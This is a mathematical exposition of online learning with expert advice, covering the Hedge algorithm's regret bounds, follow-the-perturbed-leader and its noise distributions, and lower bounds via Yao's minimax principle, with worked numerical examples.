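In the 101-round sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, the leader is half a point ahead before every round from the second on, and then loses 1. With two actions and 101 rounds, the recommended learning rate is 0.234. A lead of half a point then raises the leader's probability only slightly above one half, to

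$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.234/2}}\approx0.529$$

The decision-maker therefore has an expected loss of 0.25 in the first round and 0.529 in each of the last 100, or 53.2 in total. The best action, A, loses 50, so the expected regret is 3.2. This is below the bound of 5.9, and follow-the-leader has a regret of at least 50. Over 1,001 rounds, with the learning rate reset to 0.074, Hedge has an expected regret of 9.6, compared with at least 500 for follow-the-leader.

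The bound is loose here mainly because step 4 keeps only the best action's weight and drops the rest. A and B finish half a point apart, so B's weight is nearly as large as A's, and dropping it adds 2.7 to the bound.

A fair coin does slightly better than Hedge on this sequence, because the record is useless when the option with the better record always loses the next round. The coin does far worse when the record is informative. If an opponent in matching pennies shows heads in all 10,000 rounds, the expected number of losses is about 30 with Hedge and 5,000 with a fair coin.

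Freund and Schapire apply this result to repeated zero-sum games. A player who knows the game can keep the expected loss per round to at most the game's value by using the best mixed strategy. In hindsight, some single action does at least as well as that strategy, because a mixed strategy's expected loss is an average over single actions. A player who uses Hedge therefore has an average expected loss of at most the value of the game plus $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$, without having to work out the best mixed strategy beforehand. The loss may be much lower if the opponent plays badly.

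### What the learning rate trades off

If $\eta$ is very small, the probabilities stay almost equal and Hedge is slow to favour the best action. The term $\ln K/\eta$ in the step 5 bound accounts for the resulting loss. If $\eta$ is very large, nearly all the probability goes to the leader and Hedge behaves almost like follow-the-leader. The term $\eta T/8$ covers the loss from reacting too strongly to recent losses, which an adversary can exploit in every round.

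The table compares three learning rates on the alternating sequence and on a "steady" sequence, in which A always loses 0 and B always loses 1. Each sequence lasts 101 rounds.

| Learning rate | Expected regret, alternating sequence | Expected regret, steady sequence | Bound for any sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 28.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.234 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 0.6 | 25.6 |
| Follow-the-leader | at least 50 | at most 1 | none below 50 |

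A decision-maker who knew which sequence was coming would choose a different rate for each. The middle rate limits the loss on both sequences, although it isn't the best rate for either.

The formula for $\eta$ contains $T$, but many decision-makers don't know how long the game will last. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, shows that a learning rate that falls over time, $\eta_t=\sqrt{4\ln K/t}$, keeps the regret below $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for every $T$. This bound is only $\sqrt2$ times the bound for a known $T$, or about 41% higher.

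Such a rate may still be too cautious when no adversary is trying to make the decision-maker lose. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which uses Hedge to combine macroeconomic forecasts, makes this point about Chernov's constant and also considers AdaHedge, a variant that adapts its learning rate during play. According to *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025), AdaHedge's regret is roughly $\sqrt{L^*\ln K}$, which depends on the best action's loss instead of the number of rounds.

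Freund and Schapire prove a similar result for a fixed learning rate. If the decision-maker knows in advance that the best action will lose at most $\tilde L$, a suitable rate limits the regret to $\sqrt{2\tilde L\ln K}+\ln K$. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and a best action that loses at most 100, the regret bound is 24 instead of 107.

### Public weights, private draws

Hedge computes its weights deterministically from the learning rate $\eta$ and the past losses, so anyone who knows both can compute the weights too, and only the draw is random. The guarantee holds even if the decision-maker publishes the code, the learning rate and the exact probabilities before every round. Freund and Schapire explicitly let the adversary's losses depend on the current probabilities.

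This is safe because steps 1 to 6 of the proof assume nothing about how the losses arise. They compare the weighted averages $\hat\ell_t$ with the best action's total, and the comparison holds for every possible table of losses. Slivkins remarks that a guarantee of this kind holds with probability 1, since it does not depend on chance.

The draw matters only when we go from the weighted average to the loss that the decision-maker actually pays. If $a_t$ is the action drawn in round $t$, this step relies on the equation

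$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t(a_t)\mid\text{rounds }1,\dots,t-1\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$$

The equation holds if the adversary must set the losses of round $t$ without knowing the draw, but not if it can foresee the draw. Suppose there are two actions, and the adversary gives a loss of 1 to the action about to be drawn and 0 to the other. Over 101 rounds, the better action loses at most 50, so by the theorem the weighted averages sum to at most 56. But the decision-maker loses 1 in every round, or 101 in total.

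Seeing past draws does not help an adaptive adversary break this bound. The probabilities depend only on past losses, which the adversary already knows, and each new draw is independent of the earlier ones. The equation therefore holds in every round, given the earlier rounds. Summing over all rounds extends the bound on expected regret to adaptive adversaries. Regret here is measured against the action with the lowest total observed loss, so the bound does not cover policy regret.

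A draw is also easier to keep secret than a rule, because each draw has to stay hidden only until the adversary has committed to that round's losses.

### Expected regret and the regret of a single run

The bound so far applies only to the average over all possible outcomes of the random draws. A decision-maker plays the game only once, and even when the average is low, an occasional run can go very badly.

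Littlestone and Warmuth note that if the environment does not react to the decision-maker, a single random number is enough for their bound on expected mistakes. The decision-maker draws a number $r$ between 0 and 1 before the game and uses it in every round. Applied to Hedge on the alternating sequence, this would mean playing A whenever $r$ is below A's current probability, which is 0.529 in even rounds, when A leads, and 0.471 in odd rounds from the third on, when B leads. There are three possible results:

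| Value of $r$ | Probability | Actions played after round 1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.471 | 47.1% | always A | 50 |
| Between 0.471 and 0.529 | 5.9% | always the leader | 100 or 100.5 |
| Above 0.529 | 47.1% | always B | 50.5 |

The expected loss is 53.2, the same as with fresh draws. But there is a 6% chance that the decision-maker plays exactly like follow-the-leader and loses every round from the second on. With a fresh draw in every round, the total loss has a standard deviation of about 5, so it is usually between 43 and 63, and the chance of losing all of the last 100 rounds is less than one in $10^{27}$.

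A high-probability bound limits the regret in all but a small fraction $\delta$ of runs. *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting* (2014) gives the standard version. With fresh draws, the actual regret exceeds the bound on expected regret by no more than

$$\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The argument uses Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random steps can drift from its expected value even if each step depends on the earlier ones. It therefore covers adaptive adversaries too.

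With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=1\%$, the extra term is 215 and the total is 322, or 0.03 per round. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million raises the total only to 479. In this example, bad luck in the draws may add more regret than finding the best action does, but both amounts grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

For the forecasting problem, Littlestone and Warmuth bound the probability of making many more mistakes than expected. If $b$ is an upper bound on the expected number of mistakes, the probability of making more than $(1+a)b$ mistakes is at most $e^{-a^2b/3}$, for any $a$ between 0 and 1. In the example where the expected number of mistakes is at most 128, the chance of making more than 193 is below one in 40,000, and 193 is still fewer than the deterministic guarantee of 250. The theorem requires a fresh random draw for each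 prediction, and its condition holds when the weather and the forecasts don't depend on the decision-maker's predictions.

### When the decision-maker sees only one loss

Randomness also makes it possible to estimate the losses of all the actions when the decision-maker sees only the loss of the chosen one, like the driver who never learns how long the other routes took. Hedge needs all these losses to update its weights. The Exp3 algorithm, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, runs Hedge on estimates instead. It estimates the chosen action's loss as the observed loss divided by the probability of choosing that action, and every other action's loss as 0. If an action has a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 0.5, its estimate is 2.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages out to the true loss of 0.5. A deterministic rule can't provide such estimates because it gives the other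 actions no chance of being played. Seldin proves that Exp3's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, which is $\sqrt K$ times the bound that the same method of proof gives when all the losses are visible. The estimates depend on the decision-maker's past draws, so the losses given to Hedge depend on its earlier choices even if an oblivious adversary sets the real losses. The analysis therefore needs the guarantee against adaptive adversaries, as Slivkins observes.

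## Proof that adding noise to past totals works: follow-the-perturbed-leader

Hedge turns the past totals into probabilities. An older method, follow-the-perturbed-leader, keeps follow-the-leader almost unchanged. Before each choice, the decision-maker adds a random number to every action's past total and plays the action with the lowest sum. The method's expected regret also grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

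The idea goes back to Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games. *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (Li and Tewari, 2016) describes Hannan's procedure as a simple change to fictitious play, the game theorists' version of follow-the-leader. Kalai and Vempala arrived at the same method independently more than forty years later, and learned of Hannan's work only when the game theorist Sergiu Hart pointed them to it. Their proof is much shorter than Hannan's analysis, which they admit they don't understand. They suspect that researchers rarely returned to the algorithm because that analysis is so complex.

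### The algorithm

In each round, the decision-maker

1. draws a random number for each action, uniformly between 0 and $1/\epsilon$ and independently of all earlier draws;
2. adds each number to that action's total loss so far;
3. plays the action with the lowest sum.

The decision-maker chooses $\epsilon$ before the game, and a smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise. Suppose the noise ranges from 0 to 10 and two actions have total losses of 12 and 15. The second action is chosen if the first one's noise is larger by more than 3, which happens 24.5% of the time. An action that trails by 10 or more has no chance of being chosen, whereas Hedge always gives it a small probability.

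### The proof

Kalai and Vempala prove their bound for a wide class of problems in which both the actions and the losses are lists of $n$ numbers. If $s_t$ is the loss list for round $t$, the loss of action $a$ is $a\cdot s_t$, the sum of the products of matching entries. In an ordinary choice between $K$ actions, $s_t$ lists their $K$ losses, and action $i$ is the list with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

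Write $s_{1:t}$ for the sum of the first $t$ lists and $M(s)$ for the action with the lowest $a\cdot s$. Follow-the-perturbed-leader then plays $M(s_{1:t-1}+p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the list of random numbers. The bound depends on three constants:

- $R$ is the largest loss that an action can have in one round.
- $A$ is the largest possible sum of the entries of $s_t$. (It has nothing to do with the action called A.)
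- $D$ is the largest possible difference between two actions, adding up the absolute differences between their entries.

In an ordinary choice, $R=1$ and $D=2$, because two actions differ by 1 in two places.

The proof starts with an imaginary rule that already knows the losses of the current round. In round $t$ it plays $M(s_{1:t})$, the action that will be in the lead when the round is over. Kalai and Vempala call this "be the leader" and show that it has no regret:

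$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(s_{1:t})\cdot s_t\ \le\ M(s_{1:T})\cdot s_{1:T}$$

The right-hand side is the total loss of the best single action, $L^*$. For one round the two sides are equal. For longer games, suppose the claim holds for the first $T-1$ rounds. Then over those rounds be-the-leader has lost no more than any single action, including the one that will lead after round $T$. In round $T$ be-the-leader plays that action and incurs the same loss, so the claim still holds. On the alternating sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, be-the-leader loses nothing, because the action that leads after each round is the one that had no loss in that round.

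Next comes the cost of the noise. Suppose for the moment that the decision-maker draws a single list $p$ and keeps it for the whole game. We can treat $p$ as the losses of an extra round 0. Be-the-leader has no regret in this longer game either. If $a^*$ is the best action without the noise, then

$$M(p)\cdot p+\sum_{t=1}^{T}M(p+s_{1:t})\cdot s_t\ \le\ a^*\cdot p+L^*$$

Moving $M(p)\cdot p$ to the other side leaves an extra term, $(a^*-M(p))\cdot p$. This term is at most $D/\epsilon$, because no entry of $p$ exceeds $1/\epsilon$ and the two actions differ by at most $D$. Drawing new noise in every round would not change the expected total, because the expected loss in a round depends only on the distribution of that round's noise.

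It remains to compare the imaginary rule with the real one, which doesn't know $s_t$. The real rule's noisy totals are equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length $1/\epsilon$. The imaginary rule's noisy totals fill an identical cube, shifted by $s_t$. A random point of the first cube lies outside the second in direction $j$ with a probability of at most $\epsilon s_t(j)$. Adding up the directions, the cubes overlap in all but a fraction $\epsilon A$ of their volume. Within the overlap both rules make the same choices with the same probabilities. Outside it, the real rule loses at most $R$ more. The difference is therefore at most $\epsilon RA$ per round, or $\epsilon RAT$ over the game, and

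$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total loss}]\ \le\ L^*+\epsilon RAT+\frac{D}{\epsilon}$$

More noise makes the real rule behave more like be-the-leader, which reduces the first extra term. But it also takes longer for the true losses to outweigh a misleading draw, which increases the second. The two terms are equal at $\epsilon=\sqrt{D/(RAT)}$, where the bound on regret is

$$2\sqrt{DRAT}$$

This choice of $\epsilon$ requires knowing $T$. Hannan avoided the problem by letting the range of the noise grow in proportion to $\sqrt t$, and Kalai and Vempala show that this raises the bound only by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

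### Noise on the alternating sequence

In the 101-round alternating sequence only one action has a loss in each round, so $A=1$. With $D=2$ and $R=1$, the recommended noise runs from 0 to $\sqrt{101/2}$, or about 7.1. From round 2 on, the leader is half a point ahead, and the rule picks it with probability

$$1-\frac12\Big(1-\frac{0.5}{7.1}\Big)^2\approx0.57$$

The decision-maker's expected loss is about 57, while the best action loses 50. The regret of about 7 is well below the bound of 28. Hedge does a little better, with a regret of 3.2.

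Noise between 0 and 1 would be too weak, because the rule would still pick the leader 87.5% of the time and have a regret of about 38. Noise between 0 and 100 would reduce the regret on this sequence to less than 1. But if A always lost 0 and B always lost 1, the decision-maker would pick B about 17 times in 101 rounds before A's lead became too large for the noise to reverse. With the recommended noise, it would pick B between one and two times on average.

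The bound for uniform noise is large when there are many actions and all of them can have losses in the same round, since $A$ then equals $K$. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 894, compared with 107 for Hedge. Noise from a different distribution gives a better bound. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) gives each action a random head start of one point for every tail tossed before the first head, using a coin with a small probability $\epsilon$ of heads.

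The proof that this noise is stable takes the tosses in a convenient order, always tossing next for the lowest-scoring action still in play. Tails raises that action's score by a point, and heads fixes its score. Eventually only one action is still in play, and it is at least level with all the others. With probability $1-\epsilon$ its next toss is tails, which puts it at least one point ahead. A single round can close a gap by at most one point, so the real rule and be-the-leader make the same choice, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The number of actions $K$ doesn't affect this probability bound, only the largest head start, which is at most $(1+\ln K)/\epsilon$ on average.

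Hartline's bound on total regret works out to $2\sqrt{T(1+\ln K)}$, or 363 in the same example. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, use exponentially distributed noise to get a bound closer to Hedge's. Their bound is larger than Freund and Schapire's by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and they see evidence that the difference is not just a weakness of the proof.

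### Routes through a city

The main advantage of added noise over Hedge is speed in problems with a huge number of actions. Suppose a driver crosses a city of 20 by 20 blocks every morning, always heading north or east, and learns afterwards how long each street segment took. There are about 138 billion routes, and Hedge in its basic form needs a weight for each. But the city has only 840 street segments, and a route's time is the sum of its segments' times.

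Kalai and Vempala therefore add noise to each street segment instead of each route. Each morning, the driver adds a random number to each segment's past total and runs an ordinary shortest-path program on the result. If each segment takes between 0 and 1 minute, a route of 40 segments takes at most 40 minutes, so $R=40$. The segment times add up to at most 840, so $A=840$, and two routes differ in at most 80 segments, so $D=80$. By the theorem, the regret is at most about $3{,}280\sqrt T$ minutes.

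This is a weak guarantee. Over a million trips, it allows an average of 3.3 extra minutes per trip, whereas the bound for Hedge, with losses of up to 40 minutes, allows only 0.14. Kalai and Vempala concede that the guarantees of their approach may be slightly worse than those of custom-designed algorithms, and such an algorithm already existed for routes. But their method works for any problem of this form, given a program that finds the best action for known totals. Nobody previously had an efficient and nearly optimal algorithm for one of their other examples, rearranging a search tree as people look things up in it.

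Later researchers have extended the method to rules that use extra information. In *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning*, by Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire (2016), the decision-maker adds noise to the real record in the form of made-up past rounds, then looks for the best rule. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) gives an algorithm that handles $N$ classification rules with one call to an optimization program per round. The algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}\,\log^2T$ when the inputs are random and an adversary chooses the correct answers.

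### Gumbel noise reproduces Hedge

With one particular kind of noise, follow-the-perturbed-leader and Hedge are the same algorithm. The Gumbel distribution is a standard model for extremes, such as the highest level of a river in a year. To draw a Gumbel number $G$, take a number $E$ from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and set $G=-\ln E$. The decision-maker draws such a number for every action and plays the action with the highest value of

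$$-\eta L_{t-1}(i)+G_i$$

where $\eta$ is Hedge's learning rate and $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the past loss of action $i$. Dividing by $-\eta$ shows that this is the same as subtracting $G_i/\eta$ from each total and playing the leader.

To find the probability of each action, substitute $-\ln E_i$ for $G_i$. The expression becomes

$$-\ln\big(E_i\,e^{\eta L_{t-1}(i)}\big)$$

so the highest value belongs to the action with the smallest $E_i\,e^{\eta L_{t-1}(i)}$. This product is again exponentially distributed, with a rate of $\lambda_i=e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}$. As *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) recalls in its account of the method, the probability that one of several independent exponential variables is the smallest is proportional to its rate:

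$$\int_0^\infty \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i x}\prod_{j\ne i}e^{-\lambda_j x}\,dx=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

The right-hand side is exactly Hedge's probability for action $i$.

The two proofs are also related. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), the highest noisy score is, on average, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. Here that sum is the total weight, which the proof for Hedge tracks from round to round.

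Economists knew the equivalence long before computer scientists used it. Lee, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems*, trace it to the multinomial logit model of the 1970s, which describes how people choose between options such as means of transport. They also report that with four or more actions, some rules in the same general family as Hedge have probabilities that no added noise can reproduce.

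### Which noise works

If the decision-maker sees all the losses, the shape of the noise matters little. In *Relax and Randomize*, Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$ for coin tosses and for Gaussian noise, with a method that covers any symmetric distribution. They interpret the noise as a simulation of the rounds still to come, so it shrinks as the game goes on, while Hannan's grows. Li and Tewari randomize which past rounds count instead of adding noise to the totals. Their decision-maker tosses a coin for each past round to decide whether to keep it, then follows the leader over the rounds it keeps. This also makes the average regret go to zero.

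Noise is harder to use if the decision-maker sees only the loss of the chosen action. Estimates like those in Exp3 require the action's probability, which has no simple formula for most kinds of noise. *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (2026) describes a solution called geometric resampling, in which the decision-maker keeps redrawing the noise until the same action is chosen again. An action with a probability of 0.2 takes five redraws on average, so the number of redraws is an estimate of $1/0.2$.

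In this setting, the regret depends on the noise distribution. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) relates it to the distribution's hazard rate, which measures how likely a random number is to be just above a given value if it is at least that value. With a low hazard rate, the chosen action is likely to lead by enough that one more loss rarely changes the choice. *Fighting Bandits* also conjectured that Gaussian noise, whose hazard rate grows without limit, would lead to linear regret. *Beyond the Hazard Rate* (2017) showed that noise with an unbounded hazard rate can give nearly optimal regret under mild conditions.

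More recent work favours heavy-tailed noise, which produces very large values far more often than Gaussian or exponential noise does. Lee and colleagues explain that distributions with a bounded hazard rate give regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, while suitable heavy-tailed ones give the optimal $\sqrt{KT}$. Some of these also keep regret logarithmic in $T$ if the losses come from a fixed distribution, so the decision-maker does well with or without an adversary. Lee and colleagues extend both guarantees to noise that can be negative as well as positive. If both tails are equally heavy, they prove this only for two actions. With three or more, a condition needed by the usual proofs can fail, although a different proof might still succeed.

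*A Polynomial-Time Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Matroid Semi-Bandit Problems* (2026) uses heavy-tailed noise in problems where an action consists of several components, such as the set of links that connects a computer network. It adds noise to each component and uses a simple greedy algorithm to choose the set.

The driver's problem is harder still if he learns only the total time of his trip. Wei (2026), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits*, constructs a set of actions for which no fixed noise distribution satisfies the stability condition that proofs for rival methods rely on. Wei's solution, which began with a suggestion by the AI model GPT-6 Astra, is to use Gaussian noise that adapts to the past estimates and is largest in the directions where they have varied most. On general sets of actions, this method has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors,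 whereas earlier versions of follow-the-perturbed-leader had regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

### Fresh noise and reused noise

The proof for uniform noise used a single draw for the whole game as a convenient step. A decision-maker might also want to use a single draw in practice, because new noise in every round means recomputing the leader and often switching actions. Kalai and Vempala's "follow the lazy leader" avoids most of this work by making one random draw at the start, which fixes the position of a grid with spacing $1/\epsilon$. In each round, exactly one grid point lies in the cube of possible noisy totals, and the decision-maker uses that point as the noisy total. In any single round, the point is uniformly distributed over the cube, just as with fresh noise.

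As the true totals grow, the cube moves, but the same grid point usually stays inside it. The decision-maker has to recompute with probability at most $\epsilon A$ per round. For a search tree with 100 items and a million lookups, it rebuilds the tree about once every 100 lookups. It is guaranteed to use, on average, at most two more comparisons per lookup than the best fixed tree.

A decision-maker who keeps the same noise throughout the game has the same expected loss on any fixed sequence of losses as one who draws fresh noise each round. But an adaptive adversary can use the decision-maker's past choices to work out the draw. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the noise gives A a head start of 3.4 points, so the rule plays A until its total loss is more than 3.4 above B's. The adversary doesn't know this number and gives A a loss of 1 in every round. The decision-maker plays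 A for four rounds, then switches to B.

The adversary now knows that the decision-maker switches actions somewhere between a difference of three points and one of four. Because losses are 0 or 1, the difference is always a whole number, so the adversary can predict every later choice. From round 6 on, the decision-maker loses every round. Over 10,001 rounds, its total loss is 10,000, while the better action loses at most 5,000. A larger head start would take longer to discover, but the decision-maker would lose every round in the meantime.

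With fresh noise, regret against the same adversary is at most 283 on average because, as with Hedge, the adversary can't use past draws to predict the next one. Hutter and Poland prove more generally that if the noise is independent in every round, any bound on average regret that holds for all fixed sequences also holds against an adaptive adversary. They note that the theorem requires the decision-maker to see all the losses, since otherwise past draws influence later choices, as in Exp3.

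As with Hedge, drawing fresh noise each round also makes a loss well above the expected loss less likely. Suppose the expected loss is 5,000 on a fixed sequence of 10,000 rounds. If the decision-maker draws the noise only once, Hutter and Poland's general bound shows only that the chance of the actual loss being at least 10% higher than expected is no more than 91%. With fresh noise each round, their upper bound on that chance is about one in nine million.

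## Lower bounds from random inputs: Yao's minimax principle

No algorithm can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. A direct proof looks difficult because it has to cover every possible way of randomizing. In 1977, Andrew Yao published a method that avoids this difficulty by choosing the inputs at random and working out how well the best deterministic algorithm does on average.

### A random choice among deterministic algorithms

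A randomized algorithm normally draws random numbers as it runs, but it could equally well draw them all beforehand. *Online Algorithms* (Borodin and Pankratov, 2019) describes an infinite tape of random bits that the algorithm reads as needed. For any fixed tape the algorithm is deterministic, so a randomized algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones.

For example, a player who tosses a fair coin in each of 100 rounds of matching pennies chooses one of $2^{100}$ fixed patterns, all equally likely. A player who tosses once and shows the result in every round chooses between only two, all heads and all tails.

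Hedge, too, is a random choice among deterministic rules. Each rule has a table of losses on which it loses every round. But these tables differ from rule to rule, so on any single table the average regret of the rules is still low.

### The inequality and its proof

Let $c(a,x)$ be the cost of a deterministic algorithm $a$ on an input $x$. The cost may be a number of steps, for example, or the regret. A randomized algorithm uses $a$ with probability $p(a)$. Now take any probability distribution over inputs, in which $x$ has probability $D(x)$. Yao's inequality is

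$$\max_x\sum_a p(a)\,c(a,x)\ \ge\ \min_a\sum_x D(x)\,c(a,x)$$

The left-hand side is the randomized algorithm's expected cost on its worst input. The right-hand side is the lowest average cost that any deterministic algorithm achieves on inputs drawn from $D$. So if every deterministic algorithm does badly on average against $D$, every randomized algorithm does at least as badly on some input. Such a $D$ is called a hard distribution.

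Kesselheim (2020), in *Yao's Principle*, proves the inequality in three steps:

1. The cost on the worst input is at least the average cost over inputs drawn from $D$, because a maximum is never below an average.
2. That average is a double sum over algorithms and inputs, and we can add it up in either order. It is therefore also the average, over the algorithms in the mix, of each one's cost against $D$.
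3. This average is at least the cost of the best algorithm against $D$, because a minimum is never above an average.

As *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (2015) points out, the proof only changes the order of summation, so it needs no game theory. Researchers still rely on Yao's principle. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (2026) applies it to algorithms that learn about a matrix through a limited number of queries, and *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) applies it to finding the lowest point of an unknown function.

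### A prize in one of 100 boxes

The lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Randomized Alg* illustrate the method with a banknote hidden in one of $n$ boxes, where the cost is the number of boxes the searcher opens. The searcher continues only if every box so far was empty, so each deterministic search is a fixed order of boxes. With three boxes, A, B and C, we can list every such order.

| Order of opening | Prize in A | Prize in B | Prize in C | Average |
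|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every order has a 3 somewhere in its row, so a deterministic searcher may have to open all three boxes. A searcher who picks one of the six orders at random opens two boxes on average, wherever the prize is (bottom row). No randomized search can guarantee a lower average. If the prize is equally likely to be in each box, every order takes two openings on average (right-hand column), so by Yao's inequality every randomized search takes at least two on average for some position of the prize.

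With 100 boxes, a deterministic searcher needs 100 openings in the worst case. A searcher who opens the boxes in a random order needs $(1+2+\dots+100)/100=50.5$ on average, wherever the prize is. If the prize is equally likely to be in each box, every fixed order also needs 50.5 on average, so no randomized method can guarantee a lower average. A searcher who uses a random order still has to open all 100 boxes one time in a hundred.

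There can be more than one best random method. The searcher could toss one coin to decide whether to open the boxes from 1 to 100 or from 100 to 1. Finding a prize in box 30 then takes either 30 or 71 openings, which again averages 50.5, and the average is the same for every other box.

Another version of the principle covers algorithms that may fail. *The Yao Principle (from Minimax)* compares randomized algorithms that must be right with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on every input to deterministic algorithms that must be right on a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the inputs, weighted by a hard distribution. If the searcher only has to find the prize with probability 90%, opening 90 boxes at random is enough. Against a uniformly placed prize, a deterministic searcher also needs 90 openings to succeed 90% of the time, so no randomized searcher can do better.

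### When the two sides are equal

In the box example, the lower bound exactly matched the best random method. The full form of Yao's principle is that, under certain conditions, some distribution always gives such a match:

$$\min_p\max_x\sum_a p(a)\,c(a,x)\ =\ \max_D\min_a\sum_x D(x)\,c(a,x)$$

*Favorite Theorems* (2006), a blog post on computational complexity, explains this as a zero-sum game. Alice chooses a deterministic algorithm, Ian chooses an input, and Alice pays Ian the cost. Alice's mixed strategies are the randomized algorithms, and Ian's are the distributions over inputs. The equation is then the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann had proved long before.

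*Lower Bounds for Randomized Alg* derives the theorem from the theory of linear programming. Hedge gives another proof. Suppose there are $N$ deterministic algorithms, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V$ be the left-hand side of the equation, the lowest worst-case cost that Alice can guarantee by randomizing. Alice and Ian play $n$ rounds. In each round, Alice uses Hedge to assign probabilities to the $N$ algorithms, and Ian sees these probabilities and picks the input that maximizes her expected cost.

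Alice's expected cost is at least $V$ each time, because $V$ is the lowest worst-case cost that any probabilities can achieve. Her total is therefore at least $nV$. By the theorem on Hedge, her total exceeds that of the best single algorithm by at most $\sqrt{n\ln N/2}$. So every single algorithm has an average cost of at least

$$V-\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

on the inputs that Ian picked. Drawing one of those $n$ inputs at random is thus a hard distribution that comes within $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$ of $V$. As $n$ grows, the gap shrinks to zero. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore at least $V$, and by Yao's inequality it can't be more.

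This proof works only if $N$ is finite. Equality can fail when both players have infinitely many options. Suppose Alice and Ian each name a whole number, and Alice pays 1 if Ian's is larger and nothing otherwise. The left-hand side is 1, because however Alice randomizes, Ian can name a number so large that she almost certainly pays. The right-hand side is 0, because Alice can respond to any distribution of Ian's numbers with one so large that she almost certainly pays nothing. Yao's inequality still holds, but no distribution of Ian's numbers gives a lower bound above 0.

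The online game with $K$ actions meets the conditions if the number of rounds is fixed and all losses are 0 or 1, because there are then finitely many rules and loss tables. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* shows that the adversary gains nothing from losses between 0 and 1. It also treats a game that ends at a random time, with no limit on the number of rounds. The players then have infinitely many strategies, but equality still holds because the sets of strategies are convex and compact. Roughly, this means that any mixture of strategies is also a strategy, and that every sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy.

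Even with finitely many options, the best strategies may be impossible to compute in practice. In a game of only ten rounds with two actions, exactly one of which loses 1 in each round, there are 1,024 possible loss tables and $2^{1023}$ deterministic rules, a number with 308 digits. According to *Favorite Theorems*, having to solve such an enormous linear program is one reason the principle matters less for running times than for problems in which we count only queries or messages.

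Some readers of *Favorite Theorems* wondered why Yao gets so much credit for what looks like a corollary of von Neumann's theorem. Others replied that his achievement was to model algorithms so that the theorem applies. One commenter added that Bakhvalov had used the same idea in a 1959 paper on numerical integration.

### Fair coins and the $\sqrt T$ lower bound

To apply the inequality to regret, let a fair coin decide in each round which of two actions loses 1 and which loses 0. Nobody can predict the tosses, so every rule has an expected total loss of $T/2$.

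The better action in hindsight does a little better, because one of the two will usually have been luckier. The totals of the two actions add up to $T$. If they differ by $d$, the better action has lost $T/2-d/2$. The difference behaves like a random walk that moves one step left or right in each round, and the expected distance of such a walk from its starting point is about $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$. Half of that is the expected regret:

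$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\pi}}\approx0.399\sqrt T$$

This matches Cover's value for predicting bits, which is about 40 over 10,000 rounds. Every deterministic rule has this expected regret against the coins, so every randomized rule has a regret of at least about 40 on some fixed table of losses. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 59.

*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) gets the same result by counting ties. When one action is ahead, it and the decision-maker each lose 1/2 on average in the next round, so the expected regret doesn't change. When the two actions are tied, only one of them loses in the next round, so the lowest total loss doesn't change. The decision-maker still loses 1/2 on average, so each tie adds 1/2 to the expected regret. In 10,000 rounds, the two actions are tied at the start of about 80 rounds on average.

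Known algorithms nearly match the lower bound. Greenstreet and colleagues report that an algorithm by Cover has a regret of at most $\sqrt{T/2\pi}+0.5$ when each round has exactly one losing action, which is 40.4 over 10,000 rounds. Their own algorithm handles any losses between 0 and 1, with a bound of 41.2, and its running time per round is short and doesn't depend on the length of the game.

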